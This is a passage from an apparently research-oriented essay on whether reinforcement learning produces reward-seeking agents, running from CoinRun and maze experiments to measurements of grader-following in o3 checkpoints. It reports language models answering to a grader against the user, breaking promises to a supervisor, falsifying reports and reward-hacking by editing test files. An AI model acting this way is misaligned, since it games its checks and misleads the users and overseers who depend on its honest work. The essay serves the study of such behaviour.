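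These findings have clear parallels in the games. Hermann and colleagues count repeating a feature in the input as one way to amplify it, as the extra dish grids do. In CoinRun, the end wall covers many more pixels than the coin. But a classifier receives the right answer for every training example whatever it guesses, while an agent learns only from what it tries. The supervised results therefore support the part of the amended rule about ease of learning, but do not show how exploration affects it.

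### How frequency and training settings change the balance

Later work on supervised learning helps explain why rare examples sometimes have so little effect. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) analyses a linear network trained on clusters of examples, where most examples belong to clusters that share the shortcut. The network's error on each pattern in the data shrinks in proportion to e^(−ηλt), where t is training time, η is the learning rate and λ depends on the pattern. Patterns from larger clusters have a larger λ, so the network learns them faster.

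The larger clusters also keep more influence after training has finished. In a simple case where the clusters lie in perpendicular directions at distance 1, the weight of each is

π / (σ² + π)

where π is the cluster's share of the data and σ² is the variance within clusters. If σ² is 1, a cluster with 95% of the data gets a weight of about 0.49 and one with 5% gets about 0.05, a tenth as much. If σ² is 0.01, the weights are about 0.99 and 0.83. Rare examples can therefore have nearly as much influence as common ones when they closely resemble each other, but much less when they vary a lot.

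This may not carry over to agents, since PPO is very different from a linear classifier. If it does, and the network represents moved coins as more alike than moved cheeses, that would help explain why a smaller share of changed levels seemed to be enough in CoinRun. Lim and colleagues did extend some of their results to nonlinear image networks, and found that shortcuts in real datasets were less predictive but more available than the core features.

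The balance can also change during training. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, trained networks to sort handwritten digits into low and high when the digit's colour was a misleading shortcut. The networks learned the colour quickly, and the digit's shape became dominant only later. Adding random noise to the pictures strengthened the bias towards colour, although the noise contained no information about the label. Using smaller training batches reduced the bias. Their theory assumes that the network already contains separate parts for the two features, so it explains less about how such parts arise.

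How easily a network learns a feature depends on the network as well as the feature. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) used pictures that combine a handwritten digit with a photograph of an object. A network with ReLU units relied mostly on the digit, which is simpler. Changing only the type of unit could make the network rely more on either the digit or the photograph. With enough training, though, the networks ended up relying mainly on simple features.

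This last finding seems to conflict with the coloured digits, where longer training favoured the more complex feature. The difference probably arises because a digit's shape predicted the label better than its colour did, so a network could still improve by learning shape. If both halves of the combined picture predict the label equally well, as is usual in such tests, further training does not reward moving away from the simpler half. The same difference separates Cheese on a Dish with a few changed levels, where more training helped, from CoinRun with a fixed coin, where nothing in the levels favours the coin.

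### What the agent learned earlier

The forum post suggested that agents tend to learn the simplest goal that works, because a simple goal constrains fewer of the network's weights, so more settings of the weights produce it. A commenter replied that the order in which a network learns things may matter more than simplicity. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* offers some evidence for the commenter's view.

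The two researchers trained 96 of their agents in two stages, with a different goal object in each. For example, an agent might learn to reach blue crosses and then red crosses. Redness and cross shape predict reward equally well in the second stage, but the researchers found that such an agent values the shared feature (cross shape) more, and the new one (redness) much less, than it otherwise would. When the second goal has neither feature of the first, the agent is still somewhat attracted to the first goal's features, even though they no longer predict reward.

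To explain this, they model each agent as having a value for every feature. The value of an object, v, is the sum of its features' values, and the agent reaches it with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−v)). Training on a goal object changes the values in proportion to

(1 − τv) × p(1 − p)

where τ is a constant that limits how strong the preference becomes. Each feature of the object also has its own weight, or salience, which sets how fast its value grows. The term p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the agent reaches the object half the time, but only about 0.01 when it succeeds 99% of the time. An agent that already goes to red crosses because they are crosses therefore has little left to learn about red.

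The same process might keep the mouse going to the corner in the maze games. Once the mouse succeeds in nearly every level by going there, most episodes no longer train it to do anything else. The student project on the maze network includes a similar guess about the order in which the mouse learned to seek the corner and the cheese. Nobody has tested this directly in those games.

The order of the two training stages seems to account for a fairly small part of the differences between agents. A version of the model that ignored order fitted the agents almost as well as the full version. A version that used only the last stage did worse, so what an agent trained on earlier clearly matters.

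### What the amended rule can't predict in advance

The main difficulty is measuring how easy a feature is to learn before training. If we call the corner "easy" only because the mouse learned it, the amended rule can't predict anything, because it would fit any result. Intuition is not a reliable substitute. Going to a corner of a maze sounds more complicated than moving right, yet agents in Cheese in the Corner apparently needed a larger share of changed levels than the CoinRun agents did.

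The model of feature values partly solves this. After fitting it to agents trained in one stage, the researchers could predict the preferences of agents trained in two. But they had to fit its 57 parameters, most of them saliences, to the behaviour of trained agents. The values apply to one network and one kind of maze, so anyone with a new game would have to train a set of agents and fit the parameters again.

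There is also no common scale for weighing return against ease. The formula by Hermann and colleagues quantifies the trade-off between predictivity and availability for a simple classifier, but no equivalent exists for the agents in these experiments. We therefore can't use the amended rule to calculate the share of levels that needs to be changed, which is at most 2% in CoinRun and about 10% in Cheese in the Corner.

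The agent may also learn a feature that is not on the experimenter's list of candidates. An experimenter can compare the coin with the wall, but would probably not have thought of the keys in the inventory display or the green component of a yellow line's color.

A rule might predict what most agents will do, but chance limits any prediction about a single agent. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, changing only the random seed. Just one of them strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining fully capable.

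A fair test of the amended rule would separately measure how easy each goal is to learn. One could train some mice with reward only for reaching the corner and others with reward only for reaching cheese at random places, and record how many steps each group needs to become competent. One could do the same for the end of the level and the coin in CoinRun. The rule would pass if the gap between the two goals predicted how many changed levels each game needs, before anyone ran the experiment to measure that number.

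## Whether an agent that pursues the coin is a reward-seeker

Reward predicts itself better than anything else does, so if agents learned to pursue whatever best predicts reward, we might expect them to pursue reward itself, and the coin only as a means to it. The CoinRun results don't settle whether they do, because the experimenters moved the coin but never separated it from the reward. An agent that runs past a coin worth 10 points may still be seeking reward, and an agent that finds the coin wherever it lies may be seeking the coin for its own sake.

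### Three senses of "seeks reward"

In the loosest sense, an agent seeks reward if its behaviour earns a lot of it. Every skilled agent does this in its training levels, including the CoinRun agent that only runs right. In a narrower sense, an agent seeks reward if it pursues the rewarded object, so it goes to the coin in new levels too. In the strict sense, an agent seeks reward if it represents reward, or whatever gives out the reward, and acts on that representation. Such an agent goes to the coin because the coin gives reward, and would stop if it learned that the coin no longer did.

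*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), a paper about language models, uses the strict sense. It counts a policy as reward-seeking only to the extent that the policy represents the reward signal, or the grader that assigns the scores, and its beliefs about them guide its behaviour. The policy may pursue reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. Because a policy may also seek reward in some situations and not others, the paper treats reward-seeking as a property of a model on a given range of inputs.

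In *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner (2022) instead defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. This definition depends only on the agent's choices, so the agent needn't represent reward at all. In CoinRun, it would pass up a coin that gave no reward and press a button that gave 10 points. An agent that pressed the button out of blind habit would fit Turner's definition without being a reward-seeker in the strict sense.

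In a comment on Hubinger's *Concrete experiments in inner alignment* (2019), Wei Dai pointed out that "RL agent" can mean an agent that reinforcement learning produced or an agent that maximizes the reward it receives. He suggested calling the first an "RL-trained agent" and the second a "reward-maximizer". All the CoinRun and maze agents are RL-trained, but that alone doesn't make any of them a reward-maximizer.

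### Turner's argument

Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", because the number changes the network. In the policy update shown earlier, reward enters only through the advantage, a multiplier that sets how much more or less probable each action becomes. The policy's only input is the situation, which in CoinRun is a picture. A reward of 10 after a jump therefore makes the agent more likely to jump when it sees a similar picture, but the agent receives no information that it earned 10 points or what earned them.

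In Turner's example, a person trains an AI by pressing a button whenever the AI puts trash in a trash can. Each press strengthens whatever led the AI to do so, such as recognizing trash and picking it up. Suppose the AI later works out what the button does. It could press the button itself, but this would only train it to press the button more often, and its training has given it no reason to want that. It also has a reason to avoid the button, since pressing it could make the AI stop caring about trash.

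By this account, an agent can still become a reward optimizer if thoughts about reward are already guiding its actions when reward arrives, because the update then strengthens those thoughts. But Turner sees no particular reason for an agent to have such thoughts early in training. If it puts trash away in a blue room, it could just as well think that doing so leads to blue walls as that it leads to reward.

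In reply to the objection that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, Turner argues that it selects equally for everything that always accompanies reward. Suppose an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a red goal, and nothing else in its surroundings is red. Training then favours agents that head for red things as strongly as agents that aim at reward. He adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness and produced humans, who mostly care about other things.

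Another objection comes from theorems guaranteeing that a learning algorithm will find the policy with the highest reward. These theorems assume that the agent explores thoroughly enough, which Turner argues real agents never do. A learning algorithm can't reinforce an action that the agent never takes, just as a person won't become addicted to a drug they never try, however rewarding it would be.

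Turner qualifies his claim by saying that he expects intelligent agents to care about reward to some degree, but not as their main goal. In the original essay he also allowed that some other training algorithm might produce agents that optimize reward, and said he had not analysed systems that start from a pretrained language model. In September 2023 he added a note that the essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, such as PPO. Model-free methods adjust behaviour directly from experience, whereas model-based agents choose actions by predicting their outcomes.

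The restriction doesn't affect CoinRun, where the Langosco agents were trained with PPO. But Turner's argument is mainly about agents that value reward for its own sake, and the 2026 definition also covers agents that pursue it as a means. Even if he is right about CoinRun-style training, his argument wouldn't rule out an agent that seeks reward to protect some other goal.

### The replies

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that an AI with a sophisticated understanding of the world would do better in training by choosing actions it expects to bring reward than by trying to complete the task. Training would therefore tend to select policies that aim at reward. He thought limited exploration could leave an agent aiming at the task instead, but only if reward matched task completion perfectly in practice, which he called "an extremely strong condition".

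Lukas Finnveden gave the example of an AI rewarded by human ratings, which can almost always do slightly better by working out which action will get the highest rating. Steve Byrnes answered that a slight advantage might not be enough, because other influences on training, such as regularization (which discourages overly complicated solutions), can favour a policy that earns a little less. The maze experiments give Byrnes some support. Once the cheese had moved in 1% of levels, going to the cheese earned slightly more than going to the corner, but the mice still went to the corner.

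Wei Dai described how reward-seeking could begin in an agent that receives its reward as an input. A curious agent might notice that this number changes with its own behaviour and consider trying to raise it. Any adjustment that made the agent more inclined to try would increase its reward, so training would reinforce that inclination. Quintin Pope objected that the training algorithm can't strengthen a choice that the agent never explores.

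Matthew Gray then asked about a network that already has a slight tendency to act on the reward number, and he expected the update to strengthen that tendency. Turner doubted this, because an agent that already grabs every lollipop it sees gains nothing by also thinking about reward, so training has little left to strengthen.

Gray and Turner seem to be picturing different training levels. If the agent's existing habits earn all the available reward, acting on the number earns it nothing more. If those habits sometimes fail and the number indicates a better action, an agent that uses the number earns more, and training can favour it. Christiano's reply also depends on such cases. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether training includes a new kind of distinguishing level, in which pursuing the task earns less than pursuing reward.

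Whether an agent seeks reward also depends on what type of agent it is. In the forum thread *when is reward ever the optimization target*, Seth Herd argues that capable agents will be model-based, and that a smart model-based agent will optimize for reward unless its designers take great care to prevent it. Humans are an apparent counterexample, because they plan, yet most say they would refuse a machine that simulated a life of perfectly rewarding experiences. Herd argues that humans do optimize for reward, but badly. He acknowledges that his answer is based on theory rather than the experiments or proofs the thread asked for.

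Even a model-free algorithm can train a network that keeps track of reward. Suppose an agent has two buttons and only the left one gives reward. A network with no memory learns to press left, and if the experimenter then freezes its weights and moves the reward to the right button, it keeps pressing left. A network that has a memory and receives its past rewards as input can be trained with the same algorithm over many episodes in which the rewarded button changes. It can learn to switch after a few unrewarded presses, and it will do so even with its weights frozen. This agent keeps track of which button gives reward and acts on that information, which comes close to reward-seeking in the strict sense. Turner's note about model-free methods is therefore not enough to rule out reward-seekers, because what the agent can observe and remember also matters.

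None of these replies gives a reason to expect reward-seeking in CoinRun, where the reward matches the task perfectly: the agent gets 10 points exactly when it takes the coin. The Langosco agents don't receive reward as an input, have no memory and don't plan with a model of the game. Turner and his critics should make the same prediction about these agents, so the agents' behaviour can't show who is right.

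### What running past the coin rules out

An agent that skilfully runs past a coin it could reach is not maximizing reward in that level. If it knew that only the coin gave reward, and acted on that knowledge, it would go to the coin. The result is therefore a good counterexample to the belief that reinforcement learning always produces agents that maximize reward in new situations.

The agents' running past a moved coin is weaker evidence about reward-seeking in the strict sense, because a reward-seeker can be wrong about what produces reward. In the fixed-coin levels, the agent always got its reward as it touched the coin at the right-hand end, next to the wall. That experience fits the belief that reaching the end produces reward as well as it fits the belief that touching the coin does. A reward-seeker that had learned the first belief would also run past a moved coin.

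A rough calculation shows that the result is then only weak evidence that the agent pursues the end of the level rather than reward. Suppose half of all reward-seekers would believe that reaching the end gives reward and half that getting the coin does. An agent that pursues the end always runs past the coin, and a reward-seeker does so half the time, so seeing an agent run past the coin only doubles the odds that it is an end-seeker rather than a reward-seeker. The true factor may be closer to one, because a network that finds "go to the end" easier to learn than "go to the coin" may also find "the end gives reward" easier to learn than "the coin gives reward".

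The way the Langosco agents work gives us better reasons to think that they are not reward-seekers. They had no reward input and no memory, so they couldn't find out at test time that reaching the end of the level was no longer rewarded. Such an agent could hardly have sought reward, so we can't infer from its failure to do so whether an agent with more information would have.

The critic's estimate resembles a representation of reward, but the agent that ran on through the end wall was not steering towards the place the critic rated highest. This is direct evidence against one way the network might have sought reward, although the actor could have used the critic's information only through their shared layers.

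The CoinRun agent of Shah and colleagues had a memory. In the published videos, it stays near the end of the level until time runs out. In training, the episode had always ended when the agent reached the coin there. A reward-seeker might have noticed that the episode was still going and turned back to look for whatever was missing. The agent's failure to do this counts slightly against reward-seeking, but it had never had a reason to learn to search again after an unrewarded arrival.

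### What going to the coin fails to establish

Agents went for the coin much more often when it was randomly placed in as few as 2% of training levels. Langosco and colleagues describe greater diversity as a way for the agent to learn "to distinguish the reward from proxies". This makes sense if "the reward" means the coin, which they also call "the true source of reward". Taken literally, the phrase suggests that the agent has learned to pursue reward itself, but the experiment gives no evidence of that.

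An agent that pursues the coin is easily confused with a reward-seeker because "reward" can refer to a function or to a signal. The reward function in CoinRun assigns 10 to taking the coin and 0 to everything else. An agent that goes to the coin in every level behaves as though it were maximizing that function, which is what Langosco and colleagues mean by pursuing the intended objective. The reward signal is the number that the training algorithm receives. If someone changes the function, the signal changes too, and an agent that still pursues the old function will behave differently from one that seeks the signal.

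Randomizing the coin's position separates the coin from the end of the level but not from reward, because reaching the coin still gives a reward of 10. A coin-seeker and an equally skilled reward-seeker that knows this will take the same route to a moved coin, reach it at the same step t and receive the same discounted return, 10γᵗ. Their returns are equal in every level, whether the coin moves in 2% of levels or in all of them.

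To tell a coin-seeker from a reward-seeker, we would need levels in which something other than the coin gives reward. Suppose that in a fraction q of training levels, a gem gives reward instead of the coin. Assume that the episode continues if the coin gives no reward, and that the agent reaches the coin after 50 steps and could reach the gem after 100. A coin-seeker ignores the gem, while a reward-seeker tries the coin first and goes on to the gem if it gets no reward.

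average return of the coin-seeker = (1 − q) × 10γ⁵⁰

average return of the reward-seeker = (1 − q) × 10γ⁵⁰ + q × 10γ¹⁰⁰

difference = q × 10γ¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.05q

With γ at 0.999 and q at 2%, the reward-seeker earns about 0.18 points more per episode. When q is zero, as it was in all the CoinRun training with random coins, it earns no more. Training then gives no advantage to an agent that keeps track of reward, so which of the two agents it produces depends on inductive bias.

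That bias probably favours the coin-seeker in a network like Langosco's. The coin is visible in the picture, so the network only has to learn to move towards it. A reward-seeker would also need to represent that the coin gives reward, which would never improve its choices. The two are also hard to tell apart in more capable systems. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* points out that a language model that does what its developers intend usually behaves just like one that does what its grader rewards, until the model's beliefs about the grader change.

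### Four tests for three agents

The table gives the behaviour we would expect in four tests from three agents: one that pursues the end of the level, one that pursues the coin, and one that pursues reward. The experimenters freeze the weights in every test, so any change in behaviour comes from what the agent observes and not from further training.

| Test | End-seeker | Coin-seeker | Reward-seeker | What the agent needs |
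|---|---|---|---|---|
| The coin moves but still pays | Runs to the end | Goes to the coin | Goes to the coin if it believes the coin pays, or to the end if it believes the end pays | Only the picture |
| The coin is present but pays nothing | Runs to the end | Keeps going to coins | Goes to coins at first, then stops | Its reward as an input, and a memory that outlasts the unpaid coin |
| A gem pays instead of the coin | Runs to the end | Keeps going to coins | Switches to gems after touching one and receiving reward | The same, and enough exploration to touch a gem |
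| The agent learns from a message or demonstration that gems now pay | Runs to the end | Goes to the coin | Goes to the gem on the first attempt | An input that carries the news, and earlier training that lets the agent understand it |

Langosco's and Shah's teams moved the coin in their tests, which distinguishes an agent that seeks the end of the level from one that seeks the coin. This can't identify a reward-seeker, because a reward-seeker will behave like one of the other two agents, depending on what it believes earns reward.

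In the test with a worthless coin, a Langosco network would behave as it did before, whatever it had learned in training, because it would receive the same kinds of pictures. To make the test informative, experimenters would have to supply the reward as an input and add a memory. They would also have to let the episode continue after the agent touched the coin, or carry the memory over from one episode to the next.

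Continuing to train the agent would spoil the tests with an unrewarded coin or a rewarded gem. If coins stop giving reward and training continues, even a coin-seeker will gradually stop going to them, because the updates no longer reinforce that behavior. Armstrong's team took an agent that had learned to run to the end and trained it for 100,000 more steps on a new reward function, after which it often went for coins. Reinforcement learning is supposed to do this, so the change isn't evidence that the original agent was seeking reward. A reward-seeker would adapt faster, perhaps after a single unrewarded coin, but the speed is hard to interpret without a comparison agent that can't see its reward.

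The test with a message has a different weakness. If a sign on the screen had shown the rewarded object throughout training, an agent that followed the sign to a gem might be seeking reward, or it might have learned to go to whatever the sign shows. In the second case, the sign is one more correlate. The experimenters could then make the sign show the wrong object and see whether the agent stops following it when no reward arrives.

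Even the reward number on the agent's input is only a correlate in this sense. During training, it matches the number that the algorithm uses to update the network. After training, the updates stop, and the input is all that remains of reward for the agent. An agent that works to raise the input would count as a reward-seeker on most definitions, but it is pursuing a displayed number that used to accompany reinforcement.

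### Experiments that come close to these tests

Hubinger proposed an experiment of this kind in 2019, called "reward side-channels". Throughout training, an agent with a memory would observe its reward from the previous step. At test time, the experimenters would alter the observed reward and measure whether the agent kept pursuing the original reward or switched to the new one. They would compare this agent with agents that never see reward and with agents that see in advance how much reward each available action will bring.

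Hubinger also predicted that an agent that encodes the goal in its own network should either keep scoring well on the old reward or score badly on both. An agent that takes its goal from the reward signal should score well on the new reward and badly on the old one. He published the experiment as a proposal for others to run and reported no results. It would suit CoinRun well once someone added the memory and the reward input.

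In a comment on Turner's essay, Charlie Steiner proposed a test in which the final pattern of some buttons, rather than the task itself, determines the reward. An agent does a simple task near its starting point in a small grid world, and an automatic system later sets the buttons, which are elsewhere in the grid. In 99% of episodes the system sets them to match how well the agent did the task, and in the other 1% it sets them to give a random reward. An agent that seeks reward could walk over and change the buttons itself.

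Steiner predicted that a model-free agent would almost never learn to touch the buttons if random presses usually brought a very bad reward, but that many such agents might learn to if random presses did little harm. He expected a sizeable fraction of agents that plan with a learned model to manipulate the buttons even when mistakes were heavily penalised. Turner replied that these sounded like predictions he would make too, so the two agree more than their argument over the essay's title suggests, at least about simple agents. But the test lets the agent practise with the buttons during training, so an agent that presses them might have learned a habit of pressing buttons rather than an interest in reward.

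Keys and Chests resembles the test in which the coin gives no reward, because picking up a key never brings reward directly. The agent that pursued surplus keys was evidently not maximizing reward. But a skilled agent might do the same if it wrongly believed every key would eventually lead to reward, and the Langosco network had no way to track its reward and correct that belief.

The sphere-visiting agent of Shah and colleagues had a much better chance to behave as a reward-seeker. It had a memory and could see its past reward, so it had everything it needed to track the rewarded order of the spheres, which changed at random between episodes. When its partner visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent was meant to follow until the first penalty and then explore to find the right order, but it kept following.

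This result is evidence against reward-seeking, and it is the only result on trained game agents discussed here that could easily have supported it. But it covers only one agent, whose training partners were always reliable, so the agent had little to gain from using the penalty signal. If some partners had been wrong, following the penalties would have earned more reward than following the partner, and the agent might have learned to do so.

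*11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* (2026) argues that detecting failures of this kind always requires asking how a model would have behaved under different conditions. For a CoinRun agent, the relevant condition is that the coin gives no reward, but the agent has no way to learn this. Researchers can much more easily change what a language model believes about its grader, and Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) ran a version of the message test this way in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*.

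## Whether varied training makes language models seek reward

Unlike the CoinRun agents, a large language model can represent its grader, the process that scores its output. Before reinforcement learning starts, it has learned from a huge amount of text, including text about exams, software tests and the training of AI systems. It can therefore reason about the grader, and its predictions of what the grader will reward can guide its actions.

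Some models do reason this way. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* examines checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two of these checkpoints wrote about the grader in 30–32% of their transcripts. In one example that the researchers selected, a user asked for a random odd number, a stray block of data described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

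### A feature that every task shares

Moving the coin in CoinRun weakened the agents' tendency to go to the end of the level, because doing so no longer always got them the coin. Language models train on many kinds of task, each with its own correlates of reward. Long answers may score well in one task and badly in another, and a trick that passes the tests for one program is useless for the next. But doing what the grader rewards works in every task. If agents tend to learn whatever best predicts reward, varied training might make a language model more likely to seek reward, even though it made CoinRun agents more likely to seek the coin.

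This argument overlooks another goal that works across tasks, which is doing what the user asked for. If the grader always rewards what the user wanted, a model that follows the user and a model that follows the grader earn the same reward, however varied the tasks are. Following the grader earns more only when the grader makes mistakes, for example by accepting code that recognizes the test cases and returns the expected answers without solving the problem.

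Developers can't fix reward-seeking the way experimenters corrected the CoinRun agents. The grader assigns the reward, so no training task gives a model less reward for correctly working out what the grader rewards and doing it. A better grader can remove the advantage of following the grader over following the user, but it can't make following the user earn more. For this reason, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* warns that more varied training alone may not remove reward-seeking.

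### A toy model of how reward-seeking spreads

The forum post *Physics of RL*, published in 2026 by one of the researchers behind an earlier paper on training models not to scheme, turns the argument about variety into a mathematical model. It divides a language model's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't. Each kind of task, with its own grader, is an environment. In each environment:

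expected reward = p × R + (1 − p) × L

Here p is the probability that an attempt involves reasoning about reward. R is the average reward of those attempts, which the post calls the reward-seeking skill. L is the average reward of the other attempts, called the local skill because it consists of habits that may work only in that environment. The skill gap is positive if R is larger than L.

Training can change all three quantities. The toy model represents each as a log-odds, so that it stays between 0 and 1. Let z, x and y be the log-odds of p, R and L. If training moves each one in the direction that raises expected reward, as a basic policy update does, they change at these speeds:

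dz/dt = a × p(1 − p) × (R − L)

dx/dt = b × p × R(1 − R)

dy/dt = c × (1 − p) × L(1 − L)

The constants a, b and c, which the post calls learnabilities, set how fast each quantity can change. In the first line, reasoning about reward becomes more common as long as it earns more than the alternative. In the other two lines, each skill improves faster the more often the model uses it. Both skills can eventually reach a perfect score, so reward-seeking has no permanent advantage.

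In a single environment, reasoning about reward starts out rare, so it spreads slowly even if it works better. Meanwhile, the model gets a lot of practice at the local skill, which may catch up before reward-seeking becomes common. Reward-seeking can still prevail if it starts with a large enough advantage and the local skill improves slowly, or if the reward-seeking skill improves fast enough to overtake the local one.

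With many environments, what the model learns in one can carry over to the others. Suppose there are N identical environments, and an improvement in one produces a fraction k of the same improvement in each of the others. The speed of learning is then multiplied by

1 + (N − 1)k

Each of the three quantities has its own k. If reasoning about reward carries over well between environments and local skills hardly carry over, adding environments speeds up learning to reason about reward but not learning local skills. The critical diversity is the number of environments above which reward-seeking prevails.

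### How many environments it takes

We can work out the critical diversity by hand in a simplified case. Suppose reasoning about reward carries over completely (k = 1) and local skills don't carry over at all (k = 0). The reward-seeking skill stays at 0.8, the local skill starts at 0.3, and a and c are equal. Training stops when the local skill also reaches 0.8. Reward-seeking wins if it makes up at least half of the attempts by then.

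Dividing the equation for p by the equation for L removes time from the calculation. Integrating the result from the starting share p₀ to one half gives

N × 2.29 = 1/p₀ − 2 + ln((1 − p₀)/p₀)

The 2.29 is the total push towards reward-seeking from one environment while its local skill catches up. It is the integral of (0.8 − L)/(L²(1 − L)²) from L = 0.3 to L = 0.8.

| Share of attempts that reason about reward at the start | Environments needed for reward-seeking to win |
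|---|---|
| 10% | 5 |
| 1% | 45 |
| 0.1% | 439 |

When reasoning about reward starts at a 1% share, training in one environment raises that share only to about 1.02% before the local skill catches up. The share reaches about 9% with 40 environments and about 58% with 45. The change is sudden because reasoning about reward spreads faster as it becomes more common.

When p₀ is small, 1/p₀ is by far the largest term on the right, so if reward-seeking is ten times rarer at the start, it takes about ten times as many environments. This relationship is nearly a straight line on logarithmic scales, and *Physics of RL* reports a roughly straight line from its own calculations. In the full model, the reward-seeking skill improves too, which would lower the numbers in the table.

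The number of environments needed also depends heavily on how much learning carries over between them. If only a tenth of the improvement in reasoning about reward carried over to each other environment, 439 environments would be needed for a starting share of 1%, instead of 45. If local skills carried over as well as reasoning about reward, both would speed up equally, and adding environments would make no difference in this simplified case.

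The post also simulates up to 10,000 environments that differ from one another. Each has a position in an abstract space, and learning carries over more between environments that are close together. Reward-seeking again became more common as environments were added, if it gave an advantage on average and carried over at least as well as local skills. The simulation was rescaled to keep the critical numbers manageable, so they can't be used to estimate how many kinds of task a real model would need to become reward-seeking.

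### Objections to the toy model

The post's author warns against taking the details too seriously. The toy model adds up what carries over from different environments, treats reward-seeking as a single quantity, and sorts every attempt into one of two groups. It also assumes that getting better at a task without thinking about reward doesn't help the model when it thinks about reward. This is unrealistic, since a model that has learned to program can use that skill to satisfy a grader. The author thinks including this transfer of skills would make reward-seeking easier to reach.

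Commenters on the post raised further problems. One pointed out that the toy model leaves out the resources that skills require. If reasoning about reward lets a model do well everywhere without learning many separate skills, that reasoning might come to dominate however rare it is at first. But if the model still needs all the local skills to act on that reasoning, it might do better to improve those skills and not reason about reward at all.

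The same commenter noted that reward-seeking isn't the only ability that carries over between environments. Arithmetic, for example, is useful in many tasks and has nothing to do with reward. This objection is serious because the toy model counts arithmetic, programming and following instructions as local skills whenever the language model isn't thinking about reward, and some of these skills probably carry over very well. The argument from variety is therefore a good reason to expect training to favor general habits over narrow ones, but a much weaker reason to expect it to favor reward-seeking over a general habit of doing what the user asks.

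Another commenter thought that situation-specific drives might bring the best strategies to mind more readily than thinking about reward does. The local skill would then improve faster than reward-seeking and could prevail over it.

In a long exchange about what "reward" means, the author said the toy model does not determine whether the language model thinks about what the grader wants, what will change its weights, or a number stored in memory. These would all look alike in ordinary training but could lead to different behaviour elsewhere. A model whose goal is a high stored number might overwrite that number if it could, while a model whose goal concerns changes to its weights might stop pursuing good grades once training ends.

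The starting share of reward-seeking is also hard to determine, although the result depends on it. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, a separate analysis from the research group Geodesic, similarly finds that what a model learns can depend on which strategies it tries first. Two models trained on the same tasks could therefore turn out differently because of what they had already learned from text.

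### Two copies with opposite beliefs

To find out whether a real language model seeks reward, researchers need cases where the grader rewards something other than what users or developers want. They can describe the grader's preferences in the prompt, but a capable model may recognize the description as a test and do what the user wants because it predicts that the real grader will reward that.

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, instead changed the model's beliefs by training it further on invented documents, such as news articles, training manuals and company memos. The documents describe what different parties prefer but never show an AI acting on those preferences, so the model can't copy the behaviour from them.

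The team made two copies of each model they tested. One copy read documents in which the grader prefers one style of code and another party, such as users, prefers the opposite style. The other copy read documents with the preferences swapped. Each copy trained on about 9,200 documents, half about each party. The measure is

grader gap = rate of a style when the grader prefers it − rate of the same style when the other party prefers it

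A model that follows the grader has a positive gap, and a model that follows the other party has a negative one.

The documents have to put the two parties in conflict because models infer one party's wishes from another's. In early experiments, the documents described only one party at a time. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain style, concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style. Its behaviour changed by about the same amount whichever party the documents described, so the test couldn't identify whom it was trying to please.

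### What the o3 checkpoints did

The team tested four checkpoints from a part of o3's reinforcement learning that was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They used three harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, and set four parties against each other in pairs: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. They measured the style of the checkpoints' code in 14 sets of tasks.

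On average, the checkpoints sided with the grader more as training went on, whichever other party opposed it. When neither party was the grader, the gaps changed comparatively little. This comparison is a control, because a model that had only become better at learning from documents should have responded more strongly to every party.

The evidence for an increase varied by task. In short Python tasks, an increase was almost certain for all three pairs that included the grader. But *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* estimates only a 17% probability that the gap between grader and users had grown in coding tasks that involved an ethical dilemma, and 66% in a set of ordinary programming exercises.

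The team also tested honesty. In one task, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it can finish its work only by using that tool. The invented documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and a leadership that wants honesty, or a grader that rewards honesty and a leadership that wants the task finished.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
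|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Changing the belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early checkpoint and by about 68 in the late one. The pattern was similar in a second task, where the model was under pressure to falsify reports to regulators.

The late checkpoint had already broken promises about as often before reading the documents, so the 87% doesn't mean that they taught it to do so. Learning that the grader rewards honesty did change its behaviour. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate, perhaps because all the documents mentioned honesty. The difference between the two copies is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

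### Checks on the measurement

To check the test, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with published weights, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the test correctly identified the party each version had learned to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers think its training was too weak to overcome the original model's preference for the grader. This is plausible, but the check was still only partly successful.

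As another check, Højmark and colleagues tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to reward-hack, exploiting flaws in the grading to score well without doing the task. The models had learned to edit the files containing the tests for their code. For one choice of style in short Python tasks, the average grader gap was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the reward-hacking version. In Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 to 15 points.

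The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so these models had apparently learned something broader than how to edit tests. This fits the idea that flawed graders encourage reward-seeking, because a model in the Redwood training could earn more reward by satisfying the tests than by doing the task. It also counts against the idea that reward-seeking requires very varied training, since the models became more sensitive to the grader after training only on coding tasks with tests.

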